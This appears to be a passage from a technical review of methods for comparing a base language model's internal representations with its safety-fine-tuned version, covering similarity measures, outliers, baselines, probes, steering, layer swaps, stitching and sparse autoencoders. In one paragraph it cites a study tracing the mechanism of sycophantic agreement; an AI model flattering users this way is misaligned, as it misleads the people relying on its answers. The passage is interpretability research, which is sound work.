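| Test | Model and data | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Aligned cosine | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | BERT, film reviews | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Random labels | SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
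| Shortcut | BERT, film reviews | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Shortcut | SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Output difference | SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Output difference | SmolLM2, entailment | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

Aligned cosine is the average cosine similarity after the best rotation, and shared neighbours is the overlap between each text's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. For the first two tests, the number is the area under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. For the third, it is the rank correlation between dissimilarity and the difference in the models' predicted probabilities.

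The shortcut test is probably the most relevant to safety fine-tuning, because it tests whether a measure can detect that models rely on different features. The training texts contained an extra token that indicated the label, more reliably for some groups of models than for others. CKA scored 0.38 on BERT, where random scores would give about 0.29, and 0.87 on SmolLM2, the best of the five measures in the table. It also tracked differences in SmolLM2's outputs fairly well on film reviews but hardly at all on entailment.

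CKA is therefore a reasonable default for language models, but relying on it alone is risky. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tested newer measures on ReSi and a second benchmark, also describes their performance as "very task-dependent".

ReSi's tests used only the last hidden layer, except for one that checked whether similarity falls as layers of the same network get further apart. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well any measure detects differences between models in the lower layers, and the top-layers claim depends on detecting those differences. It also includes no measure that compares activations directly in their shared coordinates, although its SmolLM2 models all started from the same weights.

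## Harmless differences that lower the score, and the baselines that expose them

A low similarity score can be as misleading as a high one. The score can fall even if fine-tuning removed nothing that the base model represented, because fine-tuning added something to a layer or moved one group of prompts away from the rest, or because a single prompt produced an extreme response.

### Moving some of the points

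Davari and colleagues proved how far linear CKA can fall when part of a dataset moves. Start with centred activations and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the stimuli, the set $S$, in place and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

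Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average original response to the stimuli that stayed in place, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the original responses, and $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. The participation ratio $D$ is an effective number of dimensions. It is 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

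Once the move is large enough, the copy's table of dot products shows little except which stimuli moved. The score then depends only on how well the original geometry separated those stimuli from the others. If it barely separated them, the score approaches a limit near zero, whatever the direction of the move. Yet some directions leave the two groups separable by the same flat boundary with the same margin. And if a later layer's weights are at right angles to such a direction, the move doesn't change that layer's output.

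In one test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube further away. Nothing changed inside either cube, but CKA between the original and altered sets of points quickly fell below 0.2. In another test, they took the representations in an image classifier's last hidden layer and shifted those of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled over 90% of the images correctly in both versions.

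Moving one image out of 10,000 had the same effect, but it had to move much further. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.001 for a point of average length in a representation with 100 effective dimensions.

They also extended the retraining experiment from the previous section to a network's whole CKA map, which shows the score for every pair of its layers. After retraining, the maps resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, close to the original 85.9%. When they lowered the CKA between all layers, accuracy was 85.4%.

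*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) did something similar with language models, training them to have low CKA with one another, and their outputs remained very similar. But both experiments optimised the score directly, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. They show that behaviour can stay the same when the score is low, but not that this is common.

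### A shift in the harmful prompts

Safety fine-tuning could plausibly cause the kind of move in the theorem. Suppose a base model's activations at some layer have unit variance along each of $p$ directions, none of which separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Half the prompts are harmful. Fine-tuning moves all of these by a distance $c$ along one new direction and changes nothing else. After centring, the new direction has a variance of $c^2/4$, so

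$$\text{CKA} = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{p+c^4/16}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^4/(16p)}}.$$

With $p = 16$, a typical prompt lies about 4 units from the average. The table gives the scores when the harmful prompts move by that distance and by twice as much. (The RSA scores assume normally distributed activations.)

| Measure | $c = 4$ | $c = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation of squared distances | 0.82 | 0.33 |
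| Normalised Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA without the new direction | 1 | 1 |

All sixteen original directions are unchanged. A probe trained on the base model would probably still work, because nothing in its training would have led it to put weight on a direction along which nothing varied. Yet CKA is only 0.24 here, compared with 0.999 in the earlier example, where fine-tuning replaced ten of the eleven directions.

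The shift may not be entirely harmless to later layers. Transformers rescale each vector according to its length before passing it to a block. At $c = 8$, a typical harmful prompt's vector grows from 4 to about 8.9 units, so the next block would receive its original features at less than half their former strength unless the weights compensated. The effect would be smaller if the vector also had a large component shared by all prompts.

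The drop is also smaller if the base model already separates the two kinds of prompt. If one of the sixteen directions did nothing but separate them, the limit given by the theorem would be 0.25 instead of 0.

A single prompt can lower CKA as much as half the prompts can, if it moves far enough. When a fraction $q$ of the prompts moves, the term $c^4/(16p)$ becomes $q^2(1-q)^2c^4/p$. One prompt out of 500 therefore lowers CKA to 0.71 if it moves about 45 units, or 11 times the typical distance from the average.

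### Identical functions with different scores

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a CKA close to 0. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, construct a pair from two hidden units whose responses are uncorrelated and vary equally. One network has $M$ copies of the first unit and one of the second, and the other network has the reverse. Each divides a unit's outgoing weight among its copies, so the outputs are identical. But the copied unit dominates the variance, and the score is

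$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 0.8 for two copies and 0.2 for ten.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation and a uniform rescaling can bring one set of activations close to the other. They conclude that "low raw CKA by itself proves little".

Fine-tuning is unlikely to duplicate units, but it could rescale them, which has the same effect on the score. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled individual units in trained image networks and adjusted the other weights so that each network still computed exactly the same function. CKA between the original and rescaled features was 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 between networks with different architectures.

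These results apply more directly to the hidden units of an MLP than to the residual stream. Rescaling one coordinate of the stream would change the vector's length and therefore the input to every later block. Rotating the stream can preserve the model's function, but rotations don't change CKA.

### Extreme activations in language models

Language models are especially prone to outliers because a few of their activations are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in a layer of LLaMA2-7B where the median size was 0.2. In that model, such values occur in just two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

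The model depends on these values but seems to use them as constants. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages had almost no effect.

If every stimulus has the same extreme value, centring removes it. The problem arises when only some stimuli have it, as happens if researchers use every token in a text as a stimulus. Suppose one token in a hundred has LLaMA2-7B's two extreme values, and the other coordinates each have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The two extreme coordinates then account for about 99% of the variance.

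If these values occur at the same tokens in both models, CKA stays above 0.999 even if fine-tuning has scrambled every other coordinate. If they occur at different tokens in the tuned model, CKA is close to 0 even if nothing else has changed.

Small differences in the input can move a model's extreme activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B's occurred at the first full stop, but moved to the start of the text when a beginning-of-sequence token was added there. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found that both this token and the first position contribute to the effect. Giving a chat template to only one of the two models could therefore lower CKA just by moving the extreme activations. This is less likely when both models receive the same input, because Sun and colleagues found these activations at the same kinds of token in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version.

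Measuring only the last token of each prompt does not always avoid the problem. In LLaMA2-7B, a one-sentence prompt would have extreme values at its last token if it ended in a full stop, but not if it ended in a question mark. If the prompts included both endings, the score would depend mostly on punctuation.

Extreme activations could produce the familiar late drop in a layer-wise profile. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last two layers. If every token is used as a stimulus, they could keep CKA near 1 through most of the network but not near the top. CKA would then drop late even if fine-tuning had changed the other coordinates equally at every layer. Recomputing the profile without the tokens that have these activations would test this explanation.

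*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the extreme values in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the MLP suddenly amplifies the first token. Later layers carry the result forward almost unchanged. Their size varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance there.

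Extreme activations may be difficult to prevent by changing a model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and extreme activations formed again inside it.

#### Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

Some coordinates are unusually large or variable across many tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied how these coordinates affect cosine similarity in four early transformers. Random pairs of tokens often had high cosine similarity, a property known as anisotropy. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of it.

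A large constant would only raise all the similarities together, so Timkey and van Schijndel also checked what made them vary. When they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones.

The BERT study by Merchant and colleagues compared models using cosine similarities between tokens. Given that result, its scores for the upper layers may have depended heavily on one or a few coordinates.

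Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions, so a coordinate can dominate a similarity score without mattering much to the output at that depth. Sun and colleagues observed a collapse because they removed extreme values in an early layer, where later blocks still depended on them.

### What each remedy discards

The simplest remedy is to omit tokens with extreme activations from both models. This keeps every coordinate, but the omitted tokens may include parts of the chat template, where safety training can have some of its clearest effects.

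Researchers can instead remove coordinates. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that one coordinate greatly inflated the cosine similarity between languages in two Gemma 3 models, and set it to zero before comparing them. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removed the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA. Five is a judgement call, and the score no longer reflects any change in those coordinates.

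Timkey and van Schijndel compared three other corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. Removing the top seven principal components usually helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing a vector's values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than the other two.

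Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that barely vary, so it can amplify noise. It also makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates. In the shifted-half example, standardising would raise CKA to 0.97 if the new direction were a single coordinate, but would barely change it if the shift were spread evenly over thousands of coordinates.

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotated the internal coordinates of five language models without changing the functions they compute, then estimated the number of meaningful principal components by shuffling each coordinate separately. The rotation changed the estimate in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, while scores that ignore rotation stayed the same. The problem is less serious for a base model and its tuned version because they share coordinates, but the shuffling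 correction still depends on a largely arbitrary set of axes.

Removing principal components avoids that dependence but can discard the change under study. In the shifted-half example, the tuned model's largest component is the shift when $c$ is 4 or more. Removing it would make the safety-trained model look almost identical to its base. This comparison is useful for testing whether the rest of the geometry stayed intact, provided that researchers report the size of the shift separately.

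#### Comparing only the order of distances

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, limit the effect of outliers by discarding the sizes of the distances. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) takes three stimuli at a time and asks whether the first is closer to the second or the third. The score is the share of triplets on which the two systems agree:

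$$\text{TSI} = P\big(\operatorname{sign}[d(x_i,x_j)-d(x_i,x_k)] = \operatorname{sign}[d(y_i,y_j)-d(y_i,y_k)]\big).$$

If ties are rare, unrelated representations score about 0.5, regardless of the number of stimuli or dimensions. Computing the exact score takes a long time for large datasets, but about 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the points in a dataset further and further away. CKA fell to nearly 0, while TSI stayed around 0.94 because about 94% of triplets ($0.98^3$) contain no moved point, so their distance comparisons cannot change.

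That guarantee is weak for safety fine-tuning, which may move half the prompts. Only an eighth of triplets then consist entirely of unmoved prompts. The score can still be much higher than this minimum. In the shifted-half example, TSI is about 0.81 at $c = 4$ and never falls much below 0.75 however large the shift, because prompts on the same side keep their order.

Ordinal similarity can also miss a change that matters. In the four-prompt example used to introduce RSA, TSI is exactly 1, although the separation between harmful and ordinary prompts tripled relative to the spread within each group. Soares and colleagues' other index, which compares the distances of two pairs with no stimulus in common, is 0.67 because the two harmful prompts have become closer together than the two ordinary ones.

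### Too few prompts

Having too few prompts inflates the usual estimate of CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared random matrices with 1,024 rows and found that the score rose towards 1 as they added columns to one of them. For two unrelated random matrices with $n$ stimuli and $p$ columns each, an approximation they cite reduces to

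$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.89.

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the bias is usually smaller. The participation ratio $D$ is a better guide than the number of coordinates. If both models have the same $D$ and their true CKA is $s$, the usual estimate is roughly

$$\frac{sn+D}{n+D}.$$

With 100 prompts and 50 effective dimensions, a true score of 0.7 would appear as 0.8, and a true score of 0 as 0.33. With 500 prompts, those scores would appear as 0.73 and 0.09. The bias can also distort the shape of a layer-by-layer profile, since it is larger in layers with more effective dimensions.

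The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables. Each diagonal entry is a prompt's dot product with itself, which is large even in unrelated models. The corrected estimator sets the diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ from the uncentred tables, and replaces HSIC with

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

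The last two terms do the centring. Dividing the result by the geometric mean of the two models' scores with themselves gives debiased CKA, which can be slightly negative for unrelated representations.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing image networks with brain recordings. When they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA changed little, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) data it didn't change at all. Debiased CKA was about 0 for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI data.

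Language-model researchers can usually add more prompts, and the correction takes almost no extra compute. But the correction removes only the bias from having few samples, so two models can still score highly because they received the same text.

### Baselines for interpreting a drop

Suppose debiased CKA between a base model and its safety-tuned version is 0.95 at layer 28. Four baselines help to interpret that number.

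| Baseline | What to compare | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Separate safety-training runs with each other | Whether the same change recurs |
| Harmless tuning | The base model with a copy tuned equally on harmless data | How much any similar training lowers the score |
| Shuffled prompts | The two models after reordering one model's prompts | What unrelated responses score |
| Resampled prompts | The same two models on repeated samples of prompts | How much the score depends on particular prompts |

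For the first baseline, researchers repeat the safety training with new random seeds. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compares seeds this way, computing CKA between every pair of small models trained under the same conditions. (The two separately pretrained BERT models that Ding and colleagues used as a threshold are a much looser standard.)

Comparing the safety-tuned models with each other shows whether a drop is systematic. Since CKA is the cosine of an angle, two tuned models that each score 0.95 with the base should score about $0.95^2$, or 0.90, with each other if their changes have nothing in common. If training changed both in the same way, their score should be close to 1. In the shifted-half example it would be exactly 1, even if the two runs moved the harmful prompts along different new directions.

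A change that recurs across seeds may have nothing to do with safety. Tuning on harmless data controls for this better than the ratio of harmful to ordinary drift that Zhu and colleagues used, because it changes the training itself. The harmless run should start from the same base model and match the safety run in number of examples, reply length, chat format, learning rate and number of steps. Even then, it may change the model by a different amount, so it helps to compare several checkpoints and choose one whose output probabilities on ordinary text have changed about as much as the safety-tuned model's.

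Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data may still be too weak a control, because safety training teaches a model to treat one class of prompts differently. A stricter control would teach it an equally sharp but harmless distinction, such as opening every answer about cooking with the same stock phrase. If CKA then falls as much on cooking prompts as it does on harmful prompts after safety training, the drop probably comes from learning to sort prompts into two classes.

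Shuffling the prompts is of little use here as a significance test, but the average shuffled score gives the lower end of the scale, and that lower end varies between measures. Armenta found that Bures similarity (also called normalised Procrustes similarity) was still 0.26 to 0.29 after shuffling the images. It was 0.38 between a trained GoogLeNet and an untrained one, whereas debiased CKA between trained and untrained networks was at most 0.06. The shuffle should reorder whole prompts. Shuffling each coordinate separately would also destroy the relations between coordinates, and the result would depend on the choice of axes, as Karasan showed.

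For the last baseline, researchers can use the bootstrap over prompts described earlier. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives 95% bootstrap intervals for CKA averaged over 91 pairs of language models. If researchers use the same bootstrap samples for the safety-tuned and harmlessly tuned models, they can also compute an interval for the difference between their drops in score.

As in RSA, researchers should leave out the entries that pair a prompt with its own copy, because including them here would bring back some of the bias that the corrected estimator removes. It is also worth recomputing the score with each prompt removed in turn, which can show why a bootstrap interval is wide. If removing one prompt out of 500 raises the score from 0.71 to nearly 1, that outlier caused the low score.

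Some stimuli make the calculation fail. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) found a CKA of nearly 0 at the first layer of RoBERTa because it used a special token whose input vector was the same for every text. Centring therefore reduced the matrix to zero. In a standard generative model, a beginning-of-sequence token would cause the same problem at every layer, because it can't receive information from later tokens.

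## Testing whether the base model's features still work

A similarity score compares two sets of activations without testing whether anything can still use them. Researchers can test this by taking something that worked on the base model, such as a probe, a layer or a dictionary of features, and trying it on the tuned model.

| Test | Input | Measurement | Sense of "intact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe transfer | Tuned activations, read by a probe trained on the base model | Accuracy, compared with a retrained probe | Information |
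| Steering | Tuned activations plus a direction found in the base model | Change in the tuned model's output | Function |
| Same-input layer test | One residual stream, given to the same layer of both models | Difference between the two outputs | Function of a single layer |
| Layer swap | One model's lower layers feeding the other's upper layers | Behaviour of the hybrid | Function |
| Stitching | The same hybrid with a learned map at the join | Behaviour after training the map | Information, in a form that upper layers could use |
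| Feature dictionary | Activations from both models | Reconstruction error and active features | Information, and when each feature is active |

### Probe transfer

A researcher can train a linear probe on the base model's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They can then apply it unchanged to the tuned model and compare its accuracy with that of a new probe trained on the tuned model.

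| Base probe on tuned model | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The property is still readable in much the same way |
| Low | High | The property is still readable, but its position or direction has changed |
| Low | Low | A linear probe can no longer read the property |

The second case has two possible causes. A probe measures how far an activation lies along some direction and compares the result with a threshold. If fine-tuning shifts every prompt's activation by the same distance along that direction, accuracy can fall to chance even though the two groups are as far apart as before. Refitting only the threshold would fix this. The other possible cause is that the direction separating the groups has turned, in which case refitting the threshold would not help much.

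Du and colleagues ran this test with probes for whether a statement is true. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on the base model scored 81–99%, and probes retrained on the instruct model scored 82–99%. The two never differed by more than four percentage points, and the base model's probe did better on three of the six sets. The directions learned from the base model therefore still separated true statements from false ones in the instruct model.

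A probe can also find information that the model does not use, as the reasoning-trained models in the first section showed. Steering tests whether the model uses a direction by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether the answers change. Du and colleagues used the truth direction to switch answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch). In the instruction-tuned model, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90, and the tuned model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. Later layers therefore responded about as strongly to the old direction as to the new one.

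By contrast, the base model's refusal direction generally had little influence on the tuned models. A similarity score for the whole layer would average over both directions and could miss this difference.

Steering shows that later layers respond when a researcher pushes the activations in some direction, but the model may not rely on that direction when it runs normally.

### Giving a layer of each model the same input

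Unlike a layer-wise profile, a same-input test leaves out the changes that a layer inherits from below. It gives both versions of block $\ell$ the base model's residual stream, at every token position, and compares what they add to it:

$$\tilde f_\ell(x^\ell) - f_\ell(x^\ell).$$

In the earlier six-layer example, where two tuned models had almost the same profile, this difference is zero at every layer except layer 2 in the first model and layer 5 in the second.

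A test that uses only the base model's activations may miss some changes. Suppose fine-tuning trains layer 2 to write a new signal and layer 5 to respond to it. Layer 5 will still do exactly what it did before when given base activations, because they lack the signal. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with the tuned model's activations. The size of the difference is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

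### Swapping layers between models

To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers can run one model's lower layers and pass the result to the other's upper layers. The table shows the final signal for a harmful prompt when the models in the six-layer example are joined this way after layer 4. The third row adds the case where layer 5 learns to respond to a new signal from layer 2.

| Layers changed by fine-tuning | Base lower, base upper | Base lower, tuned upper | Tuned lower, base upper | Tuned lower, tuned upper |
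|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 5, working together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The two hybrids distinguish all three cases. Swapping also shows which changes matter in the finished model, whereas freezing shows which layers need to learn during training.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The join was about 60% of the way up. The 600 test prompts covered conversation, formatting and safety. For each prompt, Zhou let both models write until they first preferred different next tokens, then measured

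$$Y = \text{logit}(\text{tuned model's token}) - \text{logit}(\text{base model's token}),$$

where a logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Let $\Delta_B$ be the increase in $Y$ from replacing the base model's upper layers with the tuned ones when the lower layers come from the base model. Let $\Delta_D$ be the same increase when the lower layers come from the tuned model. Their difference,

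$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B,$$

measures how far the change in the upper layers depends on changes below.

On average, the tuned upper layers added 2.44 with the tuned lower layers and 0.76, less than a third as much, with the base model's lower layers, so $C$ was 1.68. This counts against the idea that instruction tuning puts a self-contained set of layers on top of an intact base.

Looking only at the first disagreement overstates the dependence's usual strength. $C$ was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. $C$ was positive in all five pairs wherever Zhou placed the join, from 40% of the depth to the final block.

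A fine-tuned model's upper layers do not always need its tuned lower layers. The upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths, added 3.43 with the base model's lower layers and 3.28 with OpenMath2's own. Across seven models trained from that base, $C$ ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 on a common set of prompts.

Zhou then looked for a cause by training pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as XML or reversed text. One model in each pair received ordinary format instructions, and the other received made-up codes. The codes raised $C$ by 5.6 in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because the base model's lower layers already represent familiar instructions but must learn what new codes mean. If so, safety training might depend less on new lower-layer processing when the base model already recognises the harmful requests, but Zhou did not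 test this.

#### What the base model's upper layers can still use

Swaps in the other direction test whether the base model's upper layers still work with the tuned model's representations. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) replaced the MLPs in the later layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with the base model's MLPs. Accuracy fell from 52% to 48% on MMLU, but the score on reasoning problems rose from 85% to 93%. The base model's MLPs could evidently still use much of the tuned layers' output. But on prompts that tested the model's manner as an assistant, judges preferred the unmodified tuned model's replies 95% of the time.

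The main experiment measured the gap between the prediction readable at each layer and the model's final prediction, using KL divergence in nats. Instruction-tuned models settled on a prediction at later layers than base models did. Moving tuned MLPs into the later layers of base models increased the average gap by 0.34 nats, whereas moving them into early or middle layers slightly reduced it. A random change of matched size in the later layers had almost no effect.

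This makes the later MLPs look most important, but the measure is biased towards them because it covers only the last fifth of the layers, all of which are in the group of later layers that Zhou swapped. Zhou also found no sharp boundary, since swapping layers just below that group had an effect too.

Attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, also point to the middle of the network. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how cues in a prompt bias a model's answer by swapping these patterns between training checkpoints. Swapping the patterns in a band of middle layers carried over most of the difference in behaviour between checkpoints. As a control, the paper swapped random sets of six layers outside the relevant region, and none carried over as much as 30% of the difference. Answers to prompts without cues stayed correct.

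*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also found little change in the later parts of the mechanism it traced. Nine of the ten strongest late attention heads were the same in the base and tuned models. The late heads' effects correlated at 0.96 between the two models, but the early heads' effects correlated at only 0.68. This doesn't prove that the early heads' own weights changed, because each head's measured effect also depends on the layers above it.

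#### When a swap works in only one direction

Du and colleagues tested factual knowledge using pairs of true and false statements that differed in one name, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While a model processed the false statement, they replaced its activation at one layer and token with the corresponding activation from the true one. If the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carried relevant knowledge.

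The important positions were almost the same in base and tuned models, with correlations of 0.98 or higher for the Llama models. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the models. Individual positions could still differ by up to half the scale.

Du and colleagues then took the replacement activation from the other model. Base activations almost always worked in the tuned model, but tuned activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning preserved the old representations of facts and added new ones. CKA and RSA could not have revealed this asymmetry, because they give the same score whichever model comes first.

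### Stitching with a learned map

A swap can fail because training changed the coordinates, even if the information is all there. Model stitching allows for this by putting a trainable map between the two halves, usually

$$T(x) = Ax + b,$$

while both models' weights stay fixed. If the hybrid works with the map but not without it, the upper layers can use the information once it is in the right form.

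When comparing a base model with its tuned version, it makes sense to try no map first, then a rotation, and only then an arbitrary matrix $A$. Zhou fitted a rotation on half the prompts and tested it on the rest. The average $C$ changed only from 1.609 to 1.615, so a single rotation of the whole representation did not explain why the tuned upper layers worked better with their own lower layers.

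A more flexible map can repair damage caused by fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks a harmfulness signal by a factor of 100, so that the old upper layers no longer respond to it. The map can multiply the signal by 100, and the stitched model will work again. The successful stitch then shows that the information survived, even though the old upper layers couldn't use it until the map restored its size. With 4,096 coordinates, $A$ has nearly 17 million entries, so the map itself can also learn a lot.

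In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) demonstrated both problems in image classifiers. They used a trained map to join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, then measured how well the stitched network's predictions agreed with the second network's. The first network classified images by coloured pixels that indicated the correct class, while the second had learned from ordinary photographs. When they joined the networks at deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the second one, although the two original networks relied on different features. In another experiment, neither network had been trained on images with the coloured pixels, but the map learned to use them.

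To fix this, they train the map on artificial images. For each real image, they adjust random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly like the real one. The second network may still represent the two images differently, so the map can work for both networks only if they ignore roughly the same features. When the map was trained on these images, agreement between the pixel-based network and the ordinary one fell to chance in the deeper layers.

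Athanasiadis and colleagues also compared stitching with CKA. Computing CKA on the artificial images revealed differences that ordinary CKA missed, but the scores could still differ considerably from stitching scores on the same images. They argue that stitching is easier to interpret because 95% agreement has a plain meaning, unlike a CKA of 0.95. They acknowledge that nobody has a true measure of functional similarity to check either method against.

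It is unclear how well the remedy would work for language models. One can adjust an image's pixels gradually, but text consists of separate tokens, so it would be harder to construct prompts that a layer represents identically.

### Do the base model's features still fit?

Probes and steering test one property at a time. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model learns thousands of features, and researchers can check how well those features reconstruct the tuned model's activations.

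An informal experiment in 2024 found that a base model's features usually still worked surprisingly well in its chat version. The experiment used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Replacing a chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions of them gave nearly the same prediction loss as using the chat model's own SAE. This suggested that the base and chat models' residual streams were very similar.

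There were two exceptions. The SAEs failed on tokens with unusually large activations, mainly beginning-of-sequence tokens and line breaks. These made up less than 1% of tokens, but the errors spread through later layers, so most of the analysis excluded these tokens. The SAEs also failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat weights were unusually far from its base weights.

#### The same features in different contexts

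*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation for why SAEs transfer: the features stay the same during fine-tuning but start to appear in different contexts.

One study trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, and measured the share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. In the base model, moving from web text to chat text typically raised this share by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added another 2 or 3 points, so most of the increase came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning.

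Galichin and colleagues then gave both versions of each model the same web text and looked for tokens where their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model, these were 13% of tokens in the early layers, 17% in the middle layers and 13% in the late layers, so large differences were not concentrated near the top. They measured the overlap between the active features as

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

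where $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of SAE features active on the same token in the two models. The overlap was only 0.1 to 0.5, although the SAEs could still partly reconstruct the chat model's activations.

This fits the idea that old features appear in new contexts, but the result partly follows from how the tokens were selected. Tokens with very different activations tend to have different active features, whatever the reason. SAEs also keep only the strongest features (100 per token here), so a small change can replace one feature with another, much like the threshold effect in Chopra's measurements.

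Refusal provides a more direct test. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 SAE features that harmful prompts raised most in each version of Gemma 2 2B, base and chat. Only five features were on both lists. The features on the chat model's list influenced refusals much more than those on the base model's list, which supports the view that safety training gave existing features a new role.

The result also doesn't rule out new features. The best combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine of only 0.51 with its refusal direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The chat model received prompts in its template while the base model received plain text, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the format.

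#### Features of the change itself

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 ordinary instructions with LoRA, subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's, and trained new SAEs on the differences. It then compared each new feature with the 16,384 features of an existing base-model SAE. The closest match had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.07. Yet CKA between the base and tuned models stayed above 0.93 at every reported layer.

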